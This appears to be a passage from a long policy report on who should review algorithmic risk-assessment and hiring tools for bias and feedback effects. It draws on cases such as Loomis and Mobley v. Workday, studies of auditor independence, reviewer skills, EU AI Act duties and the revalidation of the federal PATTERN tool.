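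The judgment did not overturn any decision about Ewert, ban the tools or set a deadline for the research. In 2022 Canada's auditor general found that the service was still placing disproportionate numbers of Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security. She attributed this to a different scoring form, the Custody Rating Scale, and to frequent overrides by staff. She recommended that the service review the scale with outside experts, and it agreed.

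### State v. Loomis: who was left to monitor the tool?

The Canadian service at least had a legal duty that a court could enforce. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that tools need continual checking but did not assign anyone to do it.

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge referred to his scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process because the vendor, Northpointe, kept secret how it calculated them.

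The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also required five written warnings in any report to a judge that includes the scores:

- The vendor keeps the calculation secret.
- The scores rely on data about groups, so they cannot identify particular high-risk individuals.
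- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Studies have questioned whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its developers intended it for decisions that the Department of Corrections makes after sentencing.

The court added that only jurisdictions able to maintain such tools and monitor their accuracy should use them. Loomis himself could check his criminal record and his own answers, which the court considered sufficient, but he could not check how COMPAS weighted them.

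Loomis's judge could do little more than he could. A comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argues that the warnings do not help judges decide how much to discount a score, because they do not state how serious the criticisms are. Justice Abrahamson complained that the Wisconsin Supreme Court "needed all the help it could get" to understand COMPAS, yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She wanted sentencing courts to record a tool's strengths and weaknesses in each case. Such records would help a feedback review only if somebody collected and compared them.

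Northpointe, the vendor, knew the formula, but the court did not ask it to track what happened to defendants in Wisconsin. The state's Department of Corrections was the best candidate to do the review. Its officer had prepared the report on Loomis, and it could have matched thousands of scores with later convictions. But the court addressed its warnings to judges, who see one case at a time.

Journalists did some of the checking. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an analysis of COMPAS scores obtained through a public records request in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Other researchers replied that the scores were roughly calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

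ProPublica had no commercial reason to protect COMPAS, and its analysis started a debate that neither the vendor nor the courts had begun. But the analysis could not show how the tool performed in Wisconsin, and two years of scores from one county were too few to show whether earlier decisions were distorting later scores. A journalist would struggle to do even this much in hiring, because private employers do not have to release applicants' records.

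### Mobley v. Workday: vendor and employer liability in 2026

In the most important American case on responsibility for hiring software, the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023 rather than the employers that used its screening tools. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at these companies and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

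American discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party, and that Mobley had plausibly described Workday as the employers' agent. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, or unjustified disadvantage to a protected group, to proceed because they require no proof of intent.

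| Date | Ruling | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday may be an agent of its customers | A vendor can face discrimination claims directly |
| May 2025 | Age claims may proceed as a nationwide group, for now | Other applicants aged 40 and over can join; Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period |
| July 2025 | The group includes people scored by HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 | A vendor can't separate a product from the case because another company built it |
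| May 2026 | Workday can withhold its bias tests and need not produce its customers' applicant data | Plaintiffs must seek the applicant data from employers |
| June 2026 | California's discrimination law can apply to work done at Workday's headquarters there | Applicants in other states can use that law |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal early on the age claims | The two sides continue to gather evidence |

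Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, considers where a vendor's liability would stop. A company that sells spreadsheet software is not an agent just because an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, and neither is the publisher of an open model that an employer downloads and runs on its own. The hard case is software that makes recommendations to a recruiter. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, even though they are free to.

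Under that test, a vendor's liability would depend on its customers' behaviour. The hiring experiments suggest that people can follow software more closely in some settings than in others, so the same product could make its vendor an agent at one company but not at another. Override records would become important evidence, and employers usually hold them.

California offers a firmer basis for holding vendors responsible. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability under state law must depend on its customers' liability. A vendor there is responsible for its own part in the hiring process. The state's 2025 regulations also define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system.

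The federal claims are less secure. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. If a higher court agreed, the nationwide group of applicants alleging age discrimination would lose its claim.

Federal regulators have also reduced their oversight. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, supported Mobley's agency argument in April 2024 but withdrew its guidance on hiring algorithms in January 2025. An executive order then directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money, which can include courts and prisons.

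Chang argues that Mobley's agency theory will survive because it rests on the wording of the statute and long-established common law, not on the EEOC's guidance. This reading of the law is persuasive, but Chang also treats the agreement among Judge Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence. They did not reach their views independently, because the regulators completed their rules after Lin's 2024 ruling and the lawyers wrote their latest complaint to fit it.

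Employers remain liable for discriminatory hiring under the same statutes, although Mobley chose not to sue them. An employer that loses such a case may be able to recover money from the vendor if their contract allows it.

### Each side holds half the evidence

The May 2026 ruling shows why neither Workday nor its customers could easily carry out a complete feedback review alone. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their applicants' data, so the court held that Workday did not control it. But some companies that received demands for the data told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday instead.

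Workday has tested its products for bias, but a California federal court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and Workday said the tests were for legal advice rather than business use. It had also restricted access to people who needed the tests for that advice. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the court held that mentioning the tests did not oblige it to disclose them.

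The lawsuit also involves a possible feedback problem. In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed a claim that the software can treat gaps in someone's employment history as a sign of illness or disability. If it does, gaps caused by rejections would count against applicants the next time they apply.

No single employer would see that the same applicants were being rejected everywhere. Suppose 100 employers screen applicants independently and each passes 5%. An average applicant who applies to all of them has a 0.6% chance of being rejected every time. If all 100 use the same score with the same cut-off, the chance is 95%. Real employers set different requirements, and Mobley's rejections do not by themselves prove bias. But to detect the pattern, someone would have to link applications across employers. A vendor could do this with its customers' permission, as could a regulator with the power to demand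 the data.

### Should failure to audit count as evidence of intent?

At present, an employer may be safer not knowing whether its software discriminates. To change this, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa proposed in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020) that if an employer failed to audit its automated hiring system and correct any disparate impact, a court could treat the failure as prima facie evidence of intent to discriminate. That evidence would be enough to prove intent unless the employer rebutted it.

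The idea comes from accident law, where breaking a safety rule can count as negligence without further proof of carelessness. Ajunwa calls the equivalent "discrimination per se". Rejected applicants rarely know how other applicants fared, so they struggle to prove a disparity, let alone intent. Under the proposal, the employer would have to show that its practices were not discriminatory. It could also face compensatory and punitive damages, which Title VII allows only for intentional discrimination. In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021), Ajunwa adds that employers should keep records of applications and have both internal and external audits.

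Employers can do much of a review even if they aren't allowed to inspect the vendor's model, though they shouldn't be expected to explain how it works. They know who applied, whom they hired and how those people performed. They can count applicants, compare selection rates and give some rejected applicants a trial. Correcting a problem is harder. Chang notes that an employer can reconfigure features, override decisions or end the contract, but can't retrain the vendor's model. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to scores and bias tests before they sign. A large company may get those terms, but a shop with 20 employees probably won't.

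A second objection is that knowing about a problem creates legal risk. An employer that finds a disparity and keeps using the software makes a plaintiff's case easier. Acting on the finding can be risky too. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that this was race discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

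The risk is real but limited. Pauline Kim argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* does not stop employers from auditing a system and improving it for future applicants. In that case, New Haven had cancelled results that particular candidates had already earned. Under Ajunwa's proposal, an employer that did not audit its system would also face a legal risk.

Many companies manage the legal risk of testing by having lawyers run the tests, as Maatman and colleagues recommend after the Workday ruling. Some would not test at all without the confidentiality this provides. But confidential tests are of little use in a feedback review if engineers, recruiters and customers can't see the results.

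The weakest part of Ajunwa's proposal is the step from neglect to intent. A small employer that trusted its vendor's assurances has been careless at worst. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the US Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will harm a group is not the same as intending the harm. *Ewert* suggests a better approach, which is to treat failure to check as a breach in its own right, so that nobody has to infer a motive. California has moved in this direction for hiring. Under its 2025 regulations, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recently and thoroughly it did so, and how it responded to the results.

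Either approach would depend on what counts as an audit. An employer that compared selection rates for only one year might meet its duty and still miss a problem like the fall in female applicants in the earlier example.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

Outside auditors may still be influenced by the self-interest of the vendors and employers who hire them. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) distinguish contractors, whom the audited company hires, from third parties, who have no contract with it. Many auditors who call themselves independent are contractors. Their client decides which system they examine, what data they see and often whether anyone else reads the report.

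In 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and job assessments, publicised an audit by the consultancy ORCAA. Alex Engler of Brookings objected that the audit had covered only one narrow use of HireVue's products and not the features that had drawn the most criticism. ORCAA could have fulfilled its contract and still left the public with a misleading impression.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

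The researchers then changed the arrangement for a random group of plants, assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers combined them.

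This method would be harder to apply to courts and hiring. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. A regulator could still have a second auditor repeat the calculations from the same records, which would reveal careless or dishonest work but not what is missing from the records.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental protection and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make organisations accountable. An audit's effect depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, what access the auditor has and what happens after a bad report. They suggest a public board to oversee auditors, and a national system for reporting harm so that auditors know where to look. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed people who work on audits and found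 wide support for publishing the main findings.

Independence is of limited use without access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only submit inputs and see outputs will miss problems they could find with access to the model's internal workings, training data and documentation. For a feedback review, the model's internal workings matter less than its old versions, the dates of its training data and the outcomes that followed its decisions. In hiring, the reviewer needs to get this material from both the vendor and the employer.

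University researchers often have better access than journalists and more freedom than paid auditors. Kaya and Bogers could examine more than two years of decisions because Jobindex shared its records. But organisations choose whether to grant such access, and those with something to hide are less likely to do so.

### Which tasks fit which party?

The user organisation should have the main responsibility. Its decisions create much of the feedback, it holds the outcome data, and it can change a cut-off or stop using a tool without waiting for anyone else. It should keep the log, track applicants or defendants over time, and collect notes from frontline reviewers. It should also name someone outside the team that bought the tool who can suspend its use. For courts, a state's central court administration should do this work, because a single county may have too few judges and cases. A prison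 service can give it to its research department, provided that someone outside the service sets the deadline, since the Canadian service failed despite having the data and the authority.

Vendors should do what their customers can't. They should keep old versions of their models, tell customers when and how a model changes, and correct faults for everyone. They are also well placed to organise shared studies. The trial of rejected applicants described earlier needed 14 similar employers, and Workday has more than 10,000 customers, though those customers would have to agree to pool their data.

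An outside auditor is most useful for checking this work, since a yearly visit is a poor substitute for continuous records. A regulator or court authority should choose the auditor and pay them from a fund to which user organisations and vendors contribute. Only a regulator or a court can force a vendor and an employer to hand over the evidence each holds. In the US, state agencies are more likely to do this while federal agencies give disparate impact a low priority. Researchers and journalists should have access to suitably anonymised records, because they may ask questions the others have no reason to ask.

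At the employer whose female applicants fell from 100 to 40, staff would notice the drop and ask the vendor whether the model had changed. The vendor would rescore recent applicants with the old version and check whether other customers had seen the same fall. An outside auditor could repeat both checks. If the vendor refused to help, the employer could still switch off the ranking and see whether more women applied.

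## What skills does the review require?

A court or employer that accepts responsibility for the review still has to choose people to do it. Someone who can spot a wrong score in one person's file may not know how to notice that a group of applicants is missing.

### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to describe three layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs and can override them before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people watch many cases together and can retrain or redesign the system, or change how the organisation uses it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might read patients' complaints and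 order the developers to retrain a model.

Feedback problems belong mainly to the systemic layer, because they show up in totals, and correcting one usually means changing the system or how the organisation collects data. The other two layers can still help. A recruiter's notes can give reason to suspect a problem, but someone else has to count the applications. A compliance officer can insist on a correction that the people running the system would rather postpone.

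Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on four areas of work, including hiring. In the hiring example, software transcribes applicants' recorded video interviews. A model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each applicant's fit with the job from 0% to 100%, and a hiring manager uses the ratings to decide whom to invite in person. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's rating.

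| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Audio quality, transcription errors and accents, one applicant at a time | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant themselves |
| Systemic | Technician | Technical benchmarks, fairness measures, and changes in each group's ratings over time | Warn the others or stop the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether the problems that others report are really about fairness | Warn the others, stop the software or propose a remedy |

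The technician would probably notice if the ratings of non-native speakers fell. If these applicants gave up, that would be harder to notice, because those with good microphones might be the ones who kept applying, and the group's average rating would then rise. Gaube and colleagues also list the later job performance of the people hired as a measure of success. This measure has a selective labels problem, because no one observes how the applicants who weren't hired would have performed. Their technician is trained in technical benchmarks, and that training alone would not prompt anyone to ask about applicants the manager never invited.

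Filling in the template also revealed that the organisation had formally designated two overseers, which was a weakness because each could assume that the other would act.

### From tasks to skills

The reviewer's first task is to find out where each number came from. Suppose an employer's records use the code "rejected" for everyone it did not hire, including people who withdrew on learning that they had to record a video. A reviewer who takes the code literally will study the software's rejections and overlook the applicants whom the process drove away. Data engineers and database administrators can usually trace a field back to the screen where someone filled it in. The person who knows what a code means in practice is often a clerk or recruitment assistant who has typed it for years. With bought software, the vendor holds some of this information, so the reviewer also has to know what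 to request.

Working out what caused a change takes different training. Suppose a court analyst compares detained and released defendants who had similar records when they were arrested, and finds that the detained group scores one point higher two years later. A colleague objects that the detained group now has more convictions and suggests comparing only people with the same number. The gap vanishes, and they report that there is no feedback. But detention causes some of those convictions, mainly through guilty pleas, so the adjustment has removed the effect they were looking for. Economists and epidemiologists learn to avoid this mistake, and some have also worked on estimating outcomes that nobody recorded. Many data scientists have trained mainly in prediction, where it is usually fine to add a variable if it improves accuracy.

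Comparing groups over time takes more than simple arithmetic, because totals can mislead. Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of women who apply for job X and 10% of those who apply for job Y. In the first year, 80 women apply for X and 20 for Y, and 26 of the 100 pass. In the second year, 20 apply for X and 80 for Y, and only 14 pass. The pass rate for each job is unchanged, but a reviewer who looked only at the totals would conclude that the tool had become more likely to reject women for the same job. The reviewer needs to find out why women moved from X to Y, which might be partly because of earlier rejections.

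Small samples can also mislead reviewers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The impact ratio is 0.75, below the example vendor's own minimum of 0.8, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. By the formula used earlier for trial hires, a study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 30% and 40%. Labour economists and the industrial psychologists who design selection tests routinely deal with such questions.

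Someone also has to know how arrests, bail or hiring work from day to day. When a defendant misses a hearing, an American judge can issue a warrant, and the police may later arrest the defendant on it. An analyst who doesn't know this could count that arrest as a new crime, and so count one missed hearing as two failures. In hiring, an analyst might find that new staff with low scores often leave within six months and take this as proof that the scores work. A supervisor could explain that those people were given the night shifts. Pretrial officers, court clerks, defence lawyers, recruiters and line managers have this kind of knowledge.

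Legal mistakes can undermine a review before it starts. An employer may delete its applicants' ethnicity data to protect their privacy and then find that it can't compare groups, or it may keep the data without a lawful reason. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, to make it easier to use such data lawfully. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, includes a new Article 4a, which lets organisations that use AI systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The quoted words closely describe feedback, but the article doesn't require organisations to look for it.

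The conditions are awkward for a review that lasts several years, because the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not give other parties access to it. A lawyer who understood the review's purpose would therefore have the team save yearly totals for each group, which it can keep after deleting the individual records if the groups are large enough that nobody is identifiable. The lawyer would also check whether an outside statistician counts as another party. Data protection officers know the privacy rules, but employment lawyers are more likely to know which ways of choosing rejected applicants for a trial are lawful.

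These skills don't help if the reviewer can't have the system stopped. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help with a review, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

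The authority to suspend a tool usually belongs to a senior manager or court administrator. Having that authority may not be enough, because people hesitate to intervene when they fear the consequences of being wrong. They also need a plan for working without the tool. If 2,000 applications are waiting and nobody has time to read them, the employer will probably switch it back on.

### Why one person seldom suffices

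Few people have all these skills, and the skills are most useful in combination. Consider a county where defendants with high scores begin to miss court more often. A statistician can show that the rise is too large to be chance. A pretrial officer may know that high scorers now have to report to an office across town on the mornings of their hearings. Only an administrator or senior judge can change the schedule. Without the officer, the statistician might conclude that high scorers had become less reliable and recommend supervising them more closely.

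The people who know most about a tool often have a conflict of interest, because they chose it, configured it or used it in the decisions under review. Their knowledge is essential, but they shouldn't decide whether the tool has failed.

A team can also fail if everyone waits for someone else to report a problem. Gaube and colleagues' hiring example suggests that one named person should be responsible for deciding whether to suspend a tool. They also found that filling in the template properly required expertise in the work itself, the technology and AI governance. The Netherlands Court of Audit reached a similar view of its own work. In 2021 it developed a multidisciplinary framework that covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*.

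The teams below are sketches, and the time each person needs would depend on the number of tools and the state of the records.

| Task | Large court system | Employer of 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the review and suspend the tool | Deputy court administrator from outside the unit that chose it, half-time | Operations or finance director, a few hours each quarter |
| Trace the data | Data engineer, full-time | Human resources administrator, two days a month, with a named contact at the vendor |
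| Estimate causes and missing outcomes | Economist or statistician, full-time | Outside statistician, about five days a year, shared with similar employers |
| Compare groups over time | Analyst, full-time | The same administrator, using a spreadsheet that the statistician has set up |
| Explain daily practice | Pretrial officer, half-time, and a quarterly meeting with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer | A recruiter and a line manager, once a quarter |
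| Advise on the law | Court lawyer, one day a week | Outside employment lawyer, one or two days a year |

The court team needs a little over four full-time posts. A state can afford that but most counties can't, which is another reason to place the review in the central court administration. Because of judicial independence, the team can't tell a judge how to decide a case, but the lead should be able to remove a faulty score from the papers that judges receive. The prosecutor and defence lawyer matter because each has an incentive to notice errors that the other would be happy to ignore.

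An employer of 300 people that loses and replaces 15% of its staff each year makes 45 hires a year. If 80% of the men it hires do well and 90% of the women do, the software could be holding women to a higher standard. Testing that difference reliably takes about 200 hires of each sex, or nearly nine years of recruitment. The employer can test for a difference in pass rates sooner, because it has more applicants than hires. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each year, it has a good chance of detecting a gap between pass rates of 20% and 15% within a single year.

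A small employer therefore gains more from orderly records than from having a statistician on staff. Its administrator can track who applies and who passes, and leave questions about job performance to studies that pool data from several employers. The director may help most before the employer buys a system, by getting the vendor to agree in the contract to announce each new version and supply past scores.

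Skills also fade. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, and that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Scheduled analyses with a written conclusion are therefore better than having someone watch a dashboard. An employer could also have recruiters assess a small random share of applications without seeing the system's scores. This would keep the recruiters in practice and show the reviewers how much the scores normally influence decisions.

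### What the EU AI Act says about competence

Three articles of the AI Act deal with competence. Article 4 covers every vendor and user organisation, while Articles 14 and 26 concern high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools and some criminal justice tools. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

Article 4 covers AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Organisations originally had to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff, as far as they could. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support its development, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In *AI literacy*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecommunications and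 other networks, explains that organisations do not need standardised training, certificates or an AI officer. It still recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm.

The amendment makes a limited difference to feedback reviews, because an employer could have satisfied even the original wording with a good general course on AI that did not teach staff how to study the applicants it had rejected.

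The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* is more specific. It requires vendors to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it in any particular case, and stop the system safely.

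Monitoring for anomalies is the ability most relevant to feedback, but a system with a feedback problem may not show any. If close supervision produces the violations that a risk assessment tool predicted, the tool will seem to work as well as expected, or even better. An overseer also needs to be suspicious of good results, which Article 14 does not mention.

User organisations have their own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). This comes closer to what a review requires, because a trained person may still lack power or time. However, it doesn't define the necessary competence or specify which layer of oversight it covers. An employer could try to comply by teaching recruiters to override individual scores while nobody examined the totals.

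Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for giving only the vendor an explicit duty to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, even though user organisations control many of its causes, including workload, training and how far people have to answer for their decisions. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving a recruiter 300 applications to check in a morning. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that vendors will treat the duty as simply a matter of notification. They argue that Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, should oblige user organisations to deal with the causes they control.

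Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a recruiter may have agreed with the software for good reasons. Proving it would usually require looking at many decisions and having some idea of what the right ones would have been. In the example with ten women and ten men, the selection looks unfair by the vendor's minimum ratio, but an employer might still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check, for instance, whether time stamps show that reviewers approved cases too quickly to have read them.

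Automation bias is also the only psychological bias that the Act names. People sometimes make the opposite mistake and distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, and Laux and Ruschemeier worry that warnings about automation bias will encourage this distrust. They acknowledge that the Act's focus could be defended, since lawmakers may prefer human mistakes to a gradual transfer of power to machines. They propose that the technical standards now being drafted refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duties change as the evidence does.

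That would improve the rules for frontline reviewers. It would do little for feedback unless the standards also covered people who work with totals.

### Guides, certificates and courses

Public auditors have some of the most practical guidance. The audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote a white paper on auditing machine learning in 2020, and updated it in 2023, because little guidance existed, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* says the white paper is for auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not experts in machine learning. It gives them a catalogue of risks and tests, and a spreadsheet that guides them through the audit. The British National Audit Office has since worked with Brazil's audit office and other partners on a newer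 catalogue that also covers change control and live operation.

Changes and live operation are the right places for an auditor to look for feedback. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, also has auditors check whether an agency assesses the risks of its algorithm at fixed intervals. But an agency could assess those risks every year without considering whether its decisions had altered its data. An auditor would have to ask about that directly and request the outcomes under each version of the system. Auditors may also lack practice. When the National Audit Office introduced the white paper, it said it was not coming across many examples of machine learning in government decisions.

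ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, including requirements for their auditors' competence. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, including its documentation and its efforts to improve. That could make a feedback review easier, because old versions and policy changes are more likely to be on file, but the certificate does not show that a particular hiring or risk assessment tool is free of feedback.

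People can earn certificates such as Advanced in AI Audit, from the auditors' association ISACA, or AI Governance Professional, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. These broad qualifications are useful for someone who has to lead a review or question a vendor. But holding one doesn't mean a person can estimate how rejected applicants would have performed, which normally takes years of study in statistics or economics.

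Courses for judges and human resources staff have a more modest purpose. UNESCO's free online course on AI and the rule of law introduces judges to algorithmic bias, which should help them understand a reviewer's report. Company training often concentrates on productivity and the use of tools, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. An hour on what to record and whom to tell about a suspected problem might be more useful to both groups than a day on how neural networks work.

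Interface proposes three tiers of training, the highest for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems such as recruitment screening. They would learn to monitor a system, recognise malfunction and drift, detect bias and decide when to intervene. Their employer would assess their competence at least once a year and whenever the system changed. The list is sensible, but trainees would also need to learn to distinguish drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance, from feedback before retraining the model. Retraining on recent data is the usual response to drift, but it can make a feedback problem worse if those data cover only the people whom the model selected.

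There is little evidence that any of this training works. Interface reports that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. It also cites a 2024 review by Lintner that found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public, and that researchers had rarely checked these tests beyond basic validity. The research on automation bias and implicit association tests described earlier gives mixed results, and none of it involved teaching people to look for feedback.

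A proper trial would have to count false alarms as well as successes. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person tries to tell real problems from harmless variation. Suppose trainees examine 40 sets of simulated hiring records, 20 of which contain a feedback problem. Before the course they flag 10 of the 20 faulty sets and 6 of the 20 sound ones. Afterwards they flag 16 of the faulty sets and 12 of the sound ones. They now catch 80% of the problems instead of 50%, but they also raise twice as many false alarms.

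Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of faulty sets flagged) − z(share of sound sets flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who guesses scores zero. The trainees score 0 − (−0.52) = 0.52 before the course and 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 after it. They have become much more willing to raise the alarm and hardly any better at knowing when to. That might still be worthwhile if a second person could check each alarm cheaply, but an employer that suspended its software every time would soon stop listening.

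Interface advises against certifying AI literacy until researchers have validated ways of measuring it, because a premature certificate could become a formality and encourage untested courses. In the meantime, a court or employer can test candidates on the work a reviewer would do. It could give them several years of simulated records, some with a planted feedback problem, and ask what they would investigate, which data they would request and what would persuade them that nothing was wrong.

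## What have mandatory checks of risk tools in courts and prisons found?

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Justice Department to review PATTERN, its risk assessment tool for federal prisoners, every year and to publish the results. The reviews have found coding mistakes, which the department corrected, and racial differences in accuracy, which remain. They have not tested for feedback, because everyone they studied had left prison before PATTERN came into use.

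### What a PATTERN score affects

PATTERN scores prisoners on up to 15 facts, including age, criminal history, disciplinary record and completed programmes. It has separate scales for men and women, with one for any reoffending and one for violence in each case. Each scale sorts people into minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the worse of a prisoner's two results counts. The scoring guide appears in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). On the men's general scale, medium risk starts at 40 points. Being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal histories add 40, while completing 11 or more programmes takes off 12.

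That one point can affect when he leaves prison. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments. Over 720 days, the higher rate gives 360 days of credit instead of 240. Prisoners can use the credits to move early to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Those at medium or high risk must also ask the warden to apply their credits, so crossing the threshold can affect more than how fast they earn credits. People convicted of certain offences, many of them violent or sexual, cannot earn these credits.

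The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired three researchers to build PATTERN in 2019. In August 2020 it hired two others, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review it. The institute that pays them belongs to the same department as the prisons. After their first review they helped rebuild the tool, so they have since been checking a version they worked on. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, call their study the first external validation of PATTERN. "External" can mean only that a study uses new data, but a reader might think it means outsiders did the work. Still, their first review was critical enough to force a rebuild.

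### Errors in the first version

The First Step Act gave the Department of Justice 210 days to produce the tool, and a government shutdown used up part of that time. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported that the published scoring guide contained three wrong sets of points and one wrong threshold. For example, the guide gave women with the longest criminal histories 20 points on the violence scale instead of 10.

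The data behind the points also contained mistakes. The developers had counted starting a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed programme. They had also used people's ages at release, although prison staff score people on their age at assessment.

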